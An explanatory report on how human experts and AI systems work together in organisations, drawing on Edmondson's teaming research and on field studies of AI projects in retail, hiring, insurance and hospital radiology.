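# Teams of human experts and AI systems in organisations: how they are structured, how they perform and how they fail

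## What is teaming, and how is it applied to work with AI?

Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that only trained specialists used to do. Hospitals use it to read scans, companies to screen job applicants, and retailers to allocate stock to shops. To build such a system, data scientists, who know how to train and test a model, usually have to learn the work from a domain expert such as a radiologist or a recruiter. Other experts then have to do their jobs alongside the finished system. Both stages depend on cooperation between parties with different knowledge, a kind of cooperation that management researchers already called teaming.

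### Teaming and the stable team

Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, coined the term "teaming". *Beyond 'Teamwork'*, the Labor Management Partnership's account of a talk she gave to union delegates in 2012, explains that "team" is a noun and "teaming" is a verb. A team is a group with fixed membership, while teaming is something people do, even with colleagues they have just met. In *Teaming in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Edmondson said she had begun to think that "teams are not the solution to getting the work done". Her reason is that a stable team takes time to build, and an organisation facing a new problem cannot know in advance whose skills it will need.

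Edmondson (2012), in *Teamwork On the Fly*, compared teaming to a pickup basketball game rather than the set plays of a team that has trained together for years. She also gave the example of emergency-room clinicians, who gather to solve one patient's problem and then move on to other patients with other colleagues, whereas a surgical team that performs the same procedure every day is a stable team.

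She accepts that stable teams can still work. At Simmons Bedding Company, in the early 2000s, conventional teams saved $21 million in operating costs in a year without layoffs. But Simmons had fairly steady customers and purely domestic operations, and nobody there had to do a fundamentally new kind of work. Teaming is for the opposite conditions. It is difficult because people from different professions clash, junior staff keep quiet in front of senior staff, and nobody has time to get used to anyone else's habits.

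Her main example is the Water Cube, the swimming venue of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, which dozens of people from 20 disciplines and four countries designed and built. Early on, a Chinese and an Australian architecture firm each developed its own design, and one participant recalled that one group worked in secret. The project's leaders sent the few specialists who knew both cultures well to spend time in each other's firms, and the architects eventually produced a new design that both sides preferred. The leaders also brought all the experts together at the start, whereas most building projects pass drawings from one discipline to the next. But they divided the project into separable parts, gave each part to a subteam, and called meetings only when an issue affected more than one part, and only for the people it concerned.

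That choice rests on a distinction Edmondson takes from the organisational theorist James Thompson. Work can be pooled, where each person does a share without input from the others; sequential, where one person needs what another has finished; or reciprocal, where people adjust to each other as they go. Reciprocal work takes the longest to agree on and is the most likely to become a bottleneck, so she advises leaders to attend to it first and not to hold meetings about the other two kinds.

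Some light structure helps strangers start working together quickly. Edmondson and Melissa Valentine studied hospitals that had divided their emergency rooms into "pods", each staffed by a fixed combination of roles, for example three nurses and three doctors of different seniority. Clinicians, who may not know one another's names, take a role when their shift begins. They spend less time coordinating, responsibilities are clearer, and patients wait less.

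Edmondson lists five behaviours that teaming requires. People speak up, which includes asking questions, admitting errors and raising objections. They experiment, treating each plan as provisional. They reflect on how the work is going at regular intervals, whether daily, weekly or monthly, depending on its rhythm. They also listen intently and integrate what they hear into something new, and these last two behaviours make up most of what "collaborating" means.

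Nearly all of this carries a social risk. Asking a question can make someone look ignorant, and admitting a mistake is riskier still. Members of a stable team learn over time whom they can trust, but people who are teaming have only just met. They have to act as if they trusted one another, although Edmondson says they do not. This is why she gives so much weight to psychological safety, the shared belief among members of a group that they can ask questions, admit mistakes and object without being punished. People in such a group expect disagreement, and the term does not imply that they are comfortable. Leaders create psychological safety mostly by asking real questions themselves and saying when they do not know something.

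Most of the cases in *Teamwork On the Fly* are successes that Edmondson chose to illustrate teaming, so they explain the idea better than they test it. Her research in operating rooms, from a decade earlier, comes closer to a test.

### Sixteen hospitals learn a new operation

In conventional open-heart surgery, the surgeon splits the breastbone, looks directly at the heart and clamps the aorta, the body's main artery, from the outside. A technique that came onto the market in the late 1990s used a small cut between the ribs instead. The team threaded a deflated balloon into the aorta and inflated it to block the vessel from within. The surgeon could neither see nor feel the balloon, so an anaesthetist helped to follow its path on ultrasound, and the nurse and the perfusionist (the technician who runs the heart-lung machine) watched the monitors to check that it stayed in place. Surgeons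 were used to giving the orders in the operating room, but they now depended on one of these colleagues to tell them if the balloon moved.

In *Disrupted Routines*, Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano (2001) studied 16 hospitals that adopted the technique, drawing on 165 interviews conducted over five months in 1998. They ranked the hospitals by how well established the new operation had become, using clinical data on all 669 such operations from the hospitals' first six months of using it. All 16 had first-rate cardiac departments, and the manufacturer had given every team the same three-day course.

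The successful hospitals differed from the others in how their teams went about learning. Edmondson and colleagues compared the seven most successful hospitals with the seven least successful, and judged that psychological safety marked the early operations in all seven of the most successful and in two of the least successful. The surgeon actively coached the team in all seven of the most successful hospitals and in one of the least successful. Size, resources, academic status, a history of innovation and senior management's backing did not distinguish the hospitals that succeeded from those that did not, although the researchers grant that the 16 departments may have been too similar for these factors to show an effect.

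*Framing for Learning* (Edmondson, 2003) illustrates this with two of the hospitals, under the pseudonyms Chelsea and Mountain. Chelsea was a leading academic centre, and its surgeon had a national reputation, had already performed 60 of the new operations elsewhere and had advised the manufacturer on the design. He took no part in choosing the team or in its practice run, because he thought the team needed training but he did not. He also declined to wear the head camera that would have let the others see what he saw, and a nurse explained that she could not see if an artery was bleeding. Chelsea eventually gave up the technique. Mountain was a community hospital with little record of innovation. A junior surgeon there picked people who had worked together before, rehearsed the operation with the full team and often wore the camera. He told his colleagues that the surgeon had to become "a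 partner, not a dictator". Mountain became one of the most successful users of the technique among the manufacturer's customers.

In a companion paper, the same three researchers studied how quickly teams improved at the operation, using procedure times for 660 patients at the 16 hospitals. According to *Teamwork Characterizes Surgical Teams That Are Faster Learners of New Procedures* (2001), an announcement by INFORMS, the society that published the paper, teams at all the hospitals tended to get faster with practice, but at significantly different rates. One of the quickest learners was slower than average for its first seven cases. By its fiftieth case, the researchers' model estimated that a comparable operation would take about 132 minutes there, compared with 220 at the average hospital. At case 40, the estimates ranged from 143 minutes at the fastest hospital to 305 at the slowest.

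Teaming is a theory about working without stable membership, and the fuller comparison in *Disrupted Routines* did not find that stability helped, although the researchers had expected it to. Status made no difference either. The fast hospital had handpicked its team and kept the same people together for the first 15 cases, while a slow one had assigned whoever was available, and a member of its staff said, "We don't have any real teams here." But one of the hospitals that abandoned the technique had also insisted on an unchanging team. In *Shortening the Team Learning Curve* (2002), an interview in Cath Lab Digest, Edmondson said the important thing was whether and how the surgeon invited the others into a new kind of teamwork. She added that she and her colleagues saw hardly any sign of staff successfully speaking up against a surgeon's lead when the surgeon had not invited it.

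Edmondson and colleagues studied only 16 hospitals, too few to test the link between psychological safety and success statistically, and they described their ideas as speculative. In a later analysis of the same 16 teams, *Speaking Up in the Operating Room*, Edmondson (2003) again found that coaching by the leader and ease of speaking up correlated with success, but she presented these correlations only as tests of plausibility. Causation could also run the other way, since people may find it easier to speak up in a team whose operations are going well. The interviews were held during the same period, so they cannot rule this out. The finding that hospitals learned at different rates rests on firmer measurements, but the explanations for those differences rely on case studies.

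The study also doesn't cover teaming with a machine that produces its own judgements, because the balloon was an instrument and made no recommendations for the team to believe or doubt. It is early evidence about how people team around a new technology when some of the information the senior expert used to see goes to others in the room instead.

### Big teaming and Living PlanIT

In *Building the Future* (2016), a book written as a narrative, Edmondson and the journalist Susan Salter Reynolds extended the idea from the operating room to whole industries. They contrast a refrigerator, which a household can buy, plug in and use, with a telephone, which is useless until somebody has also arranged wires, poles, an exchange, regulations and other subscribers. No single company can arrange all of that. Innovations like the telephone require what they call big teaming, which is intense collaboration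 between professions, companies and industries whose ways of thinking have little in common.

Their case is Living PlanIT, a start-up that Steve Lewis, a former Microsoft executive, founded to build a "smart city" from scratch in northern Portugal. The city, PlanIT Valley, would showcase the company's software, an "Urban Operating System" that would connect buildings, sensors, traffic lights and people. When Cisco (2011) announced an alliance with the start-up, the two companies said they intended PlanIT Valley to become Europe's largest sustainable development.

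Software people, architects, builders, property developers and city officials had to work together on the project, and they got on badly. They differed over how long things should take, how much risk was tolerable and what counted as good work, and each group took its own habits for granted. Edmondson (2021), in *Big Teaming for Audacious Innovation*, quotes a lead software developer who said that even if the property firm working with his company told them everything, "we don't understand it". An engineer on the project thought the professions had come to share a language, but he was speaking about five years in. Edmondson mostly recommends what she had recommended for smaller groups, especially psychological safety. She also recommends a vision that leaders expect to revise and a willingness to start with small steps.

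Nobody built the city, which was planned for 225,000 people. Da Costa Monteiro de Carvalho and Campos (2013), in *Developing the PlanIT valley*, had already noted difficulties in getting resources and securing what they called a licence to operate. Mind Tools' *Building the Future*, a review of the book, reports that construction had not begun by the end of the book and that money was a problem. The company had turned to licensing its software and had run a project at London City Airport that tracked passenger movements and let travellers order goods by phone. In her TED talk, *How to turn a group of strangers into a team*, Edmondson said of the demonstration city that "not a whole lot had happened". The company continued after the book was published, and Porto Protocol's *Living PlanIT* (2019) describes its plan to monitor water quality in the river Douro.

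Martínez Euklidiadas, in *Smart cities that failed along the way*, argues that the venture collapsed because its developers did not form a united team and so could not attract investors. If he is right, the venture failed to do what the book recommends. But he offers no evidence, and the lack of money could just as well have caused the partners to leave.

*Building the Future* is a case study of one start-up, Living PlanIT, and is not about AI. Its strength as evidence is that the authors followed the company as events unfolded, before they knew the outcome, whereas most business books work backwards from a famous success. But the company fell short of its goal, and a single such case can show why collaboration across industries is hard without showing that the authors' advice makes it succeed. Hong (2020), in a review also titled *Building the Future*, liked the book but raised two doubts.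 First, Living PlanIT may simply have been lucky to gather so many gifted mavericks. Second, when professions meet, each tends to treat its own knowledge as central and everyone else's as peripheral, so a leader must resolve a contest over power as well as a clash of cultures. Hong's point about power applies directly to AI projects, where data scientists and domain experts can each believe that theirs is the knowledge that matters.

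### Two kinds of team

The people who build an AI system are teaming in Edmondson's ordinary sense. They are all human, they come from different professions, and the group often breaks up when the system is finished. Her account of jargon, status and fear of looking foolish applies to them unchanged.

The people who work with the finished system are in a different position, because software does part of the work. "Human–AI teaming" is an established phrase for this, but the research behind it comes largely from a different tradition than Edmondson's. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reviews that research and builds its own framework on the theory of situation awareness, which concerns how well team members perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. It defines a team as a group with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence,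 which is close to the stable team that Edmondson set out to get away from. It briefly cites the cardiac surgery research to support the point that roles in a team sometimes have to shift. The paper proposes a research agenda and does not test whether Edmondson's behaviours improve results when one of the members is an AI. Edmondson wrote about AI in teams in 2026.

Some of her theory changes when the colleague is a machine. Lou and colleagues observe that AI places less of a social and emotional burden on the people who work with it. A junior doctor, for example, can ask a chatbot a naive question without embarrassment. They also observe that an AI may be too accommodating and cannot bear full responsibility for a decision. Psychological safety still matters, because disagreeing with an AI can carry an interpersonal risk. A radiologist who thinks the software is wrong may have to say so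 in front of the department head who bought it.

Organisations arrange work between experts and AI in five main ways:

1. The AI advises and the expert decides. A radiologist looks at a scan on which software has marked a suspicious area, then writes the diagnosis.
2. The organisation sorts cases between them. Software clears the mammograms it rates as very low risk, and radiologists read the rest.
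3. The organisation divides the task into parts. An AI extracts qualifications and dates from job applications, and a recruiter interviews the candidates.
4. The AI joins a group. Three managers planning a product put their problem to a chatbot during the meeting and argue over its suggestions along with their own.
5. Experts direct AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps with tools, and review the output. A software engineer assigns a fault to an agent, which edits the code and runs the tests, and the engineer decides whether to accept the change.

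Sorting cases and splitting up tasks both divide the labour, so the human and the AI do not each do the whole job. In Thompson's terms, sorted cases are pooled work, and the radiologist and the software hardly need to interact once somebody has set the sorting rule. Divided tasks are sequential, so an error in the extracted dates passes to the recruiter. Advice is also sequential, but the expert has to judge the same thing the software has just judged. Group discussion is reciprocal, and so is directing an agent, at least when the engineer sends the work back with corrections rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. If Edmondson's account applies to work with AI at all, it should matter most in the reciprocal arrangements and least where the organisation has only sorted the cases.

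### Augmentation and synergy

Saying that one of these arrangements "works" can mean two things. Augmentation means that the human and AI together do better than the human alone. Synergy means that they do better than either one alone. If H is the human's accuracy, A the AI's and T that of the two together, augmentation requires T > H, while synergy requires T to exceed both H and A. Synergy therefore always includes augmentation, but augmentation guarantees synergy only when the AI is no more accurate than the human.

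Suppose a doctor working alone reads 80 scans in 100 correctly and an AI reads 90 correctly. Both are right on 75 scans and both are wrong on 5. In the other 20, the disputed cases, the AI is right in 15 and the doctor in 5. Assume that when the doctor works with the AI's advice, she still gets the 75 right and the 5 wrong, so her score depends only on the disputed cases. If she takes the AI's answer in 10 of the 15 cases where it is right, and keeps her own in 3 of the 5 where she is right, together they score 88. This is augmentation, because they score 8 more than the doctor alone, but it is not synergy, because the AI alone would have scored 90. She would have to settle at least 6 of the 20 disputed cases correctly to beat her own unaided score, and at least 16 to beat the AI's.

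Whether an organisation needs augmentation or synergy depends on its alternatives. Where the law, a professional rule or patients require a doctor to make the diagnosis, the AI cannot work alone, so the sensible comparison is with the doctor as she works today. Augmentation is then enough, and a hospital that refused a useful tool for lack of synergy would give up 8 correct diagnoses in every 100. A bank that screens card payments for fraud can let the software run by itself. If the bank wants only accuracy, an analyst who reviews every decision is worth her salary only when she and the software together beat the software alone, that is, when there is synergy. The bank may still want her there so that a known person answers for a blocked payment, but that is a different reason, and a gain in accuracy over the unaided analyst does not support it.

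## How do data scientists and domain experts build an AI system together?

Before anyone can use an AI system, data scientists and domain experts have to decide together what it should predict, which records it should use, and what counts as a good prediction. Data scientists know which questions a model can answer from past data, while domain experts know how people do the work, which often differs from the official procedure, and can tell when a number in a database doesn't mean what its label suggests.

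Data scientists and domain experts build an AI system in five steps, although they go back and forth between them. They choose a problem together, and the experts explain what the data mean. Somebody labels past cases with the right answers so that the model can learn from them. Both sides judge the results, and the developers then hand the system over to the people who will use or maintain it. Most of the evidence comes from ethnographies, in which a researcher spends months or years inside one organisation. These studies show in detail how a project went, but not how often projects go that way or whether the experts' involvement made the system more accurate.

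### Choosing the problem

Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, in *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, compare two projects at "Weave", their pseudonym for a large fashion company based in New York. They followed its AI developers from October 2019 to December 2023. The developers worked in a separate unit that grew from ten people to more than fifty and reported directly to the chief operating officer. This meant they did not have to compete with other divisions for resources, but they could not order anyone in those divisions to talk to them.

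The first project began in May 2020 and dealt with stock. Every week Weave distributed about 5,000 products among some 180 North American stores, and some stores got too much while others ran out. The head of supply chain explained the process to the developers, who mapped it and saw that allocators alone decided how much each store received. Weave had ten allocators. Their supervisor, who worked with them daily, emailed each one to tell them to offer the developers times for interviews.

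The allocators used a platform that forecast sales and recommended stock in proportion, so a store with a fifth of a product's forecast sales would get a fifth of the stock. They often overrode its recommendations. One said he sometimes knew that a store would sell a product more slowly than forecast, and he called this a feeling that comes from doing the job for a while. Knowledge like this is hard to put into rules, but the developers did not have to. The allocators handled different products but all complained that the forecasts were poor, and the developers knew how to improve forecasts.

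The old forecasts came from a weighted moving average, which counts sales in some past periods more than others. The developers replaced it with a recurrent neural network, a model that processes a series of figures in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. They didn't change the allocators' screen. In the summer of 2021 the developers tried the new forecasts with a few allocators and, by their own measurements, allocation decisions improved. By early 2022 all the allocators had them.

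In July 2021 the same developers started working on staffing. Executives wanted each store to sell more for every dollar of payroll. The developers began with the retail finance managers, who monitored payroll and worked in the same office. The finance managers suspected that some store managers lacked the skill to schedule staff efficiently, so the developers sought out the store managers.

About 180 store managers worked under 36 district managers, who answered to area and regional managers. Nobody could introduce the developers to all the store managers. The developers sorted the stores into nine groups by productivity and picked one store manager from each, but had to go through a regional manager and then a district manager every time. They reached five of the nine. At a store in Los Angeles, they waited nearly half an hour and met only an assistant manager, because the manager was busy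 with a change of window displays. Scheduling was a small part of a store manager's job, well below handling complaints and running the shop floor.

Finance had given the stores a spreadsheet called the Census model, which calculated how many hours a store could schedule without payroll exceeding a set share of forecast sales. One store manager showed the developers a week in which she had scheduled 2,116 hours against a maximum of 1,814. Another said that you enter a random number and adjust it until the spreadsheet shows the required 5%. Store managers worked around the spreadsheet for two reasons. Several thought it underestimated the staff they needed, and most made sure that their most senior full-time staff got 40 hours, because these people helped to run the store and a pay cut would hurt morale. District managers thought schedules should follow the number of customers entering the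 store.

The stores also differed a great deal. The smallest sometimes had only two people working, while the largest had more than seventy on the roster. Some regularly sold to traders who bought discounted goods in bulk and needed no help from staff. The developers could not tell how well five managers represented all 180.

After nearly a year they were still considering several possible tools. One developer said "we don't know which wave to ride". Under pressure to deliver, they chose the finance department's idea, largely because finance had given them the most help. The tool classified stores by their past payroll performance so that finance could adjust each store's target. In a trial at 20 stores, it made no difference to revenue or costs compared with a control group, and the store managers seemed to ignore it. In November 2023 Weave dropped the tool and began looking for one to buy.

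Narayanan and colleagues draw three conditions from the contrast:

- **Jurisdictional clarity.** One occupation controls the task, and its members answer to a single line of authority. The allocators decided on allocation alone, and one supervisor could reach all ten.
- **Task centrality.** The task is a main part of the experts' job, so they have a reason to spend time on a tool for it.
- **Task enactment homogeneity.** Different experts do the task in much the same way, so a few interviews are enough to understand it.

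Allocation met all three conditions and scheduling met none, so comparing them cannot show which condition mattered most. Inexperience does not explain the failure, because the scheduling project came second. The projects also differed in a way that the three conditions only partly cover. A sales forecast can be checked against the sales records once the week is over, but nobody at Weave had settled what a good schedule was. Even if the developers had interviewed all 180 store managers, they would still have had to choose between three definitions of a good schedule, which they had no authority to do.

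The researchers advise companies to give developers some formal authority, for example by setting a time limit for experts to answer meeting requests. Companies can instead appoint product managers with some authority over the experts. Weave tried neither. A time limit would probably have let the developers meet more store managers sooner, but it would not have settled whose definition to use.

### Explaining the data and labelling examples

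Company records often reflect how the company is organised, and outsiders can easily misread them. *"Rolling Up the Leaf Node" To New Levels of Analysis* (Valentine and Hinds, 2021) describes a case at "AlgoCo", an online clothing retailer. Valentine spent ten months there with data scientists who were building a purchasing tool for a department of more than 200 fashion buyers and the planners who did calculations for them. The database filed every item in a hierarchy, with earrings under jewellery and jewellery under accessories. The data scientists had read these categories as descriptions of the items. One of them then pointed out that a category recorded which team had bought the item, so "women's blouse" meant something the blouse team had bought. He proposed using tags instead, so that a blouse could also be labelled as a green item or as an item from a particular supplier.

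Labelling is harder in hiring, because nobody can find out how a rejected candidate would have done. For *Hiring Algorithms* (2019), van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman spent seven months at "MultiCo", a consumer-goods multinational that received more than 10,000 applications a year for 100 trainee places. An outside vendor had sold MultiCo software in which candidates played short games meant to measure traits such as assertiveness. The human resources (HR) department chose 40 employees with top appraisal scores and asked them to play the same games. MultiCo's data scientists then built a model that scored candidates by how closely their traits matched those of the 40 employees.

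The model depended on human opinion from the start, although the vendor had promised to remove subjectivity from hiring, because the 40 top performers were identified from their appraisals. If the people who wrote the appraisals favoured a certain kind of employee, the scores would reflect that preference. The HR department also learned from the exercise that assessors had tended to choose more extraverted candidates, while the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. HR managers took this as evidence of bias and cited it when they briefed assessors.

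The three researchers also spent two years following the development of a hiring system at a large international organisation. The developers wanted the system to learn from the data without the recruiters' help, but they ended up with what the researchers call a hybrid practice, which relied on both the model and the recruiters. Working closely on the model had made both developers and recruiters think about how they knew that a candidate was good, and the developers alternated between excluding expertise from the system and including it. Narayanan and colleagues describe this process as cycles of mutual learning, in which the two groups reflect on each other's practices and negotiate a picture of the work that both can use.

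At MultiCo the reasons for keeping people involved were more practical. The HR team wanted someone to be able to correct a decision, so recruiters saw the game scores but made the selection themselves. They considered the automatic scores for video interviews unreliable and did not use them. Managers ran the later interviews and made the final choice. The disagreement continued. HR staff departed from the fixed cut-off score they had agreed on, managers overruled the AI's assessments, and the data scientists blamed both groups for using the system incorrectly.

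### Judging the results

A data scientist can measure whether a model meets its target, but it often takes an expert to see that the target leaves something out. AlgoCo sent customers clothes that they could keep or return, and the main target was an item's keep rate, the share of customers who kept it. A buyer might have 20,000 pairs of jeans to divide among dozens of styles.

The data scientists treated this as an optimisation problem. In simplified form, the tool multiplies the quantity of each style by its expected keep rate, adds up the results and searches for the quantities that give the highest total. Suppose three styles have keep rates of 80%, 75% and 70%. Moving any pairs from the first style to the others lowers the total, so without further conditions the best plan is 20,000 pairs of the first style and none of the others.

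The buyers got recommendations of this kind. The tool recommended that one buyer put every unit into a single style that she said "isn't even that good", and her colleagues joked about it. A data scientist replied that this was expected, because nobody had set the tool to spread the units across styles. The buyers had always known that a good range needs variety, but they had never had to state how much.

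Other objections were practical. The buyer of men's trousers noticed that the tool recommended some styles only in certain leg lengths, whereas she always bought a style in every length. The data scientists wondered whether short and tall customers preferred different styles. She agreed that this was a fair question, but she had other reasons for buying every length, including how she negotiated with suppliers. The data scientists changed the model to suit her. Almost every buyer had similar requirements, and the data scientists eventually let them enter their own conditions on brand, colour, price, fit and much else.

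Valentine and Hinds later reworked the study with Amanda Pratt and Michael Bernstein. The new version, *The Algorithm and the Org Chart* (2024), explains why the buyers resisted so little. When a condition came up, a data scientist would say "Let's put it in and see" rather than argue about whether it was sensible. The buyer could then check how much the condition lowered the plan's predicted performance. One such condition was that 10% of the stock must be red.

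The same arithmetic caused the clash with the organisation chart. The department divided its purchases among teams and then among individual buyers, so that each person had a manageable number of decisions and clear responsibility for them. If one buyer has 1,000 tops to choose and another has 1,000 pairs of trousers, the tool can find the best plan for each separately. If it plans all 2,000 items together, the predicted result cannot be worse, because the two separate plans are still available. It may be better, for instance if 1,200 tops and 800 pairs of trousers would suit customers more. The boundaries between the buyers' jobs therefore limited what the tool could recommend, and the department had not drawn them with the keep rate in mind. For example, when the buyer and planner responsible for plus-size tops had too much to do, the department split the job in two.

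The data scientists proposed running the tool for the whole plus-size team, whose members would then edit the plan together. When Valentine returned a year after her fieldwork, buyers were using the tool to compare several plans at once, and it did much of the calculation that the planners used to do. Some changes to the hierarchy had been planned but not yet made. The evidence for the larger plans consists of predictions from past sales, so it does not show that the company sold more after it reorganised. The boundaries originally existed because one person can look after only so many decisions, and the tool does not remove that limit.

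Narayanan and colleagues summarise two earlier studies of communication between data scientists and domain experts. Piorkowski and colleagues (2021) examined communication gaps between AI developers and domain experts, and how developers can bridge them by building a shared mental model, or common picture of the problem. Mao and colleagues (2019) studied scientific collaborations and distinguished agreement about content, which is a shared understanding of the subject and its possible solutions, from agreement about process, which covers goals and rules for working together. They found that data scientists communicated more effectively when they sought agreement about process.

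AlgoCo fits that finding well. The buyers and data scientists never agreed on what makes a good range of clothes, but they agreed to enter each condition and look at the result. At Weave, the finance, district and store managers had no common goal for scheduling, and clearer conversations between the developers and any one of these groups would not have created one.

Stice-Lusvardi, Hinds and Valentine (2023), whose study Narayanan and colleagues also summarise, found that some data scientists accepted bad practice to keep the domain experts' cooperation. They used sloppy code to manage data and looked at experiment results before all the data had come in. Early results fluctuate, so anyone who stops an experiment as soon as the numbers look good will often report an effect that does not exist.

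### Handing the system over

Weave's forecasting model was easy to hand over because the allocators kept the screen they knew. The handover is harder when the model has to become part of software that another team runs. *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (Stray, Østvold and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at a Norwegian banking and insurance company with about 2,300 employees. The researchers held 18 interviews with 15 people and observed two teams for ten days each.

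Data scientists at the company had traditionally belonged to a central unit and helped the software teams as "internal consultants", as staff called them. When the researchers visited in 2025 and 2026, two data scientists were full members of a temporary innovation team of seven. One member said the biggest obstacle in a large organisation was waiting for other people to fix things, and that the team moved faster because it could build a product from start to finish.

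Working side by side made the differences between the professions easier to deal with but did not remove them. Software developers considered a task done once data moved through the system, while data scientists then started asking whether a result that was right 95% of the time was good enough. Programming languages caused more trouble, and 11 of the 15 interviewees mentioned them. The data scientists wrote in Python, but the company's security rules and technical standards covered only Java. In one case, reviewers rejected a finished Python system, and developers had to translate it.

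The innovation team was building a system to read documents in insurance cases, and planned to hand it over to a permanent team of about ten people who ran the case-handling software and knew the insurance work. The innovation team worked on the project full-time, but it was not in the permanent team's work plan. One member of the permanent team said that with luck they might spend ten percent of their time on AI. The innovation team needed the permanent team's approval for every change to its code, and waited a long time to get it. Its members wrote that the collaboration sometimes "felt a bit like a cold shoulder". In another instance, somebody connected an AI component to an application that advisers used every day, and the advisers noticed disruptions. The two teams' managers had been meeting, but the developers had hardly spoken to each other.

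The innovation team shared its plans before building anything, presented its meetings as requests for help and described its members as "tourists" in the other team's field. Stray and colleagues argue that this openness reduced friction but could not change the permanent team's priorities or give it more time. Even when the permanent team moved to the floor just below, one of its members noticed no difference.

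The fieldwork ended before the planned handover, so the study identifies obstacles to adoption but does not show whether the company overcame them. The researchers interviewed managers and people who designed or built software, but none of the case handlers who would use the system.

### Would speaking up have helped?

Edmondson's account of teaming suggests that projects like these go wrong when people keep quiet. None of the researchers measured psychological safety, so for each failure we can only ask whether somebody knew something important and did not say it.

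In some cases somebody knew about the problem. The data scientists who agreed to look at results early knew that they should object. Weave's finance managers blamed high payroll costs on a lack of skill, while store managers filled in the Census spreadsheet for show and scheduled as they thought best. A frank conversation between them could have corrected the finance managers' theory before the developers adopted it. Most of the developers expected the scheduling tool to fail. If they kept this from the executives, their silence led to a pointless trial, although speaking up would not have given Weave a working tool. At the Norwegian company, reviews became faster after the innovation team's product manager raised the delays at a meeting.

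In other cases people spoke freely, but this changed little. Store managers told Weave's developers how they got round the spreadsheet, and district managers regularly emailed the developers advice. The developers heard three honest but incompatible answers. Before Valentine arrived, AlgoCo had a similar dispute over how to divide the women's department. The data scientists wanted to divide it by customers' age, which predicted the keep rate better than any other attribute of customers. The merchandising executives preferred price, mainly on intuition. Both sides argued their case at a meeting lasting several days, and the executives got their way because it was their department.

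Weave's developers lacked the authority that surgeons had in Edmondson's operating rooms. A surgeon leads everyone in the room, and they are all there for the same operation, so an invitation to speak can be enough. Weave's developers could invite a store manager to speak, but they could not free her from the window displays or overrule the finance department on her behalf. The leaders of the Water Cube project had the power to bring every discipline together at the start. In addition to psychological safety, teaming across departments seems to require somebody with that power who can also settle disagreements that remain after everyone has spoken.

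Experts who speak up can also put their jobs at risk. Earlier research had suggested that experts would withhold their knowledge when a technology threatened their main tasks. Weave's allocators shared theirs, and Narayanan and colleagues think they did so because they hoped to shape a tool that would matter to their work. In a book chapter by van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, also titled *Hiring algorithms*, HR staff similarly treated an AI hiring tool as a chance to reshape their own role. One of Weave's allocators had told the developers that with perfect sales forecasts "you wouldn't need us anymore". By December 2023, with the new forecasts in use, the company employed about half as many allocators as before. A leader can promise that nobody will suffer for asking a naive question, but the next experts Weave's developers approach have good reason to ask what will happen to their jobs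 if they explain their work well.

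## Does expert involvement in building make the system more accurate?

To test directly whether expert involvement makes a system more accurate, an organisation would have to build the system twice, once with domain experts and once without, and compare the two versions on the same new cases. Organisations rarely do this, because building even one version takes so much work. In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) estimated that a single hospital warning system took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees. Most of the evidence, including the studies of Weave and of the hiring system, is therefore indirect.

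Developers measure a model's accuracy by comparing its answers with labels. Experts often supply those labels, in which case the score measures agreement with the experts. Suppose a panel of radiologists labels 100 scans and gets 10 of them wrong. A model that reproduces every label scores 100% but is wrong about 10 patients, while a model that is right about all 100 patients scores 90%. Expert involvement can therefore raise a system's score without making it right about more patients.

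### Labels, inputs and the target

Besides supplying labels, experts can suggest which facts the model should take into account (its inputs) and help choose what it predicts (its target).

Labels are unreliable when experts disagree with one another or label cases under conditions unlike their normal work. Developers can choose inputs badly by leaving out something that experts always check, or by including something that reveals what the experts already think. For example, a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, might treat an order for antibiotics as a warning sign. Its score would then go up once a doctor suspects an infection, when the doctor has less need of a warning. The most common mistake in choosing a target for the model to predict is to pick something easy to find in the records, such as a billing code, instead of what the experts care about.

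Most of the figures below are AUCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the disease than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a model that always ranks the patient with the disease higher has an AUC of 1. Staff can't tell from the AUC alone how many false alarms they will face, because that also depends on how rare the disease is and what score triggers an alert.

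### A hospital tries out five tools

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed the radiology department of a large US hospital for 11 months in 2019 while it considered five AI tools. They sat in on 31 evaluation meetings and interviewed the managers in charge, most of whom were also practising radiologists.

The developers of the five tools had reported impressive results. One tool, which estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray to help doctors manage growth disorders, had an AUC of 0.989. Another looked for cancer on mammograms and had an AUC of 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than the radiologists'. The other three were for outlining brain tumours on MRI scans, classifying abnormalities on breast ultrasound, and identifying urgent chest X-rays.

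The managers first asked who had labelled the data, and they found the answers reassuring. For example, three paediatric radiologists had labelled the bone-age images, and four radiologists with between 4 and 28 years' experience had labelled the chest X-rays. The department then ran its own pilots, using labels from its own radiologists, and all five tools disappointed. One manager complained that the tumour-outlining tool "takes half the scalp with it" when the first outlines appeared on the screen.

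When the managers looked for reasons, they found that the tools had much less information than a radiologist does. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and ignored the patient's clinical details. In the developers' study, the radiologists reading mammograms saw only the current images, because the developers wanted people and software to have the same information. In a clinic, radiologists compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and the profession regards failing to do so as malpractice. A tool that outperforms radiologists who can't see the earlier images may therefore not outperform radiologists in their normal work.

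Lebovitz and colleagues describe this as a gap between "know-what" and "know-how". A label records the expert's answer (know-what) but not how she reached it (know-how), including what she compared, which further tests she wanted and whom she asked when unsure.

The managers then began to doubt their own labels. A senior neuroradiologist had outlined the tumours for the pilot, but the outline looked patchy on the screen, and colleagues described several other ways they would have drawn it. Radiologists also use different atlases to judge bone age, and the same radiologist can give a different answer on another day. A poor pilot result could therefore mean that the tool was wrong, that the hospital followed a different standard from the developers, or that its labels were unreliable. The hospital's labels for the mammogram tool were arguably worse than the developers', because the developers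 had used biopsy results and the pilot relied mostly on one radiologist's opinion. The pilots are therefore stronger evidence of disagreement between the tools and local experts than of inaccuracy in the tools.

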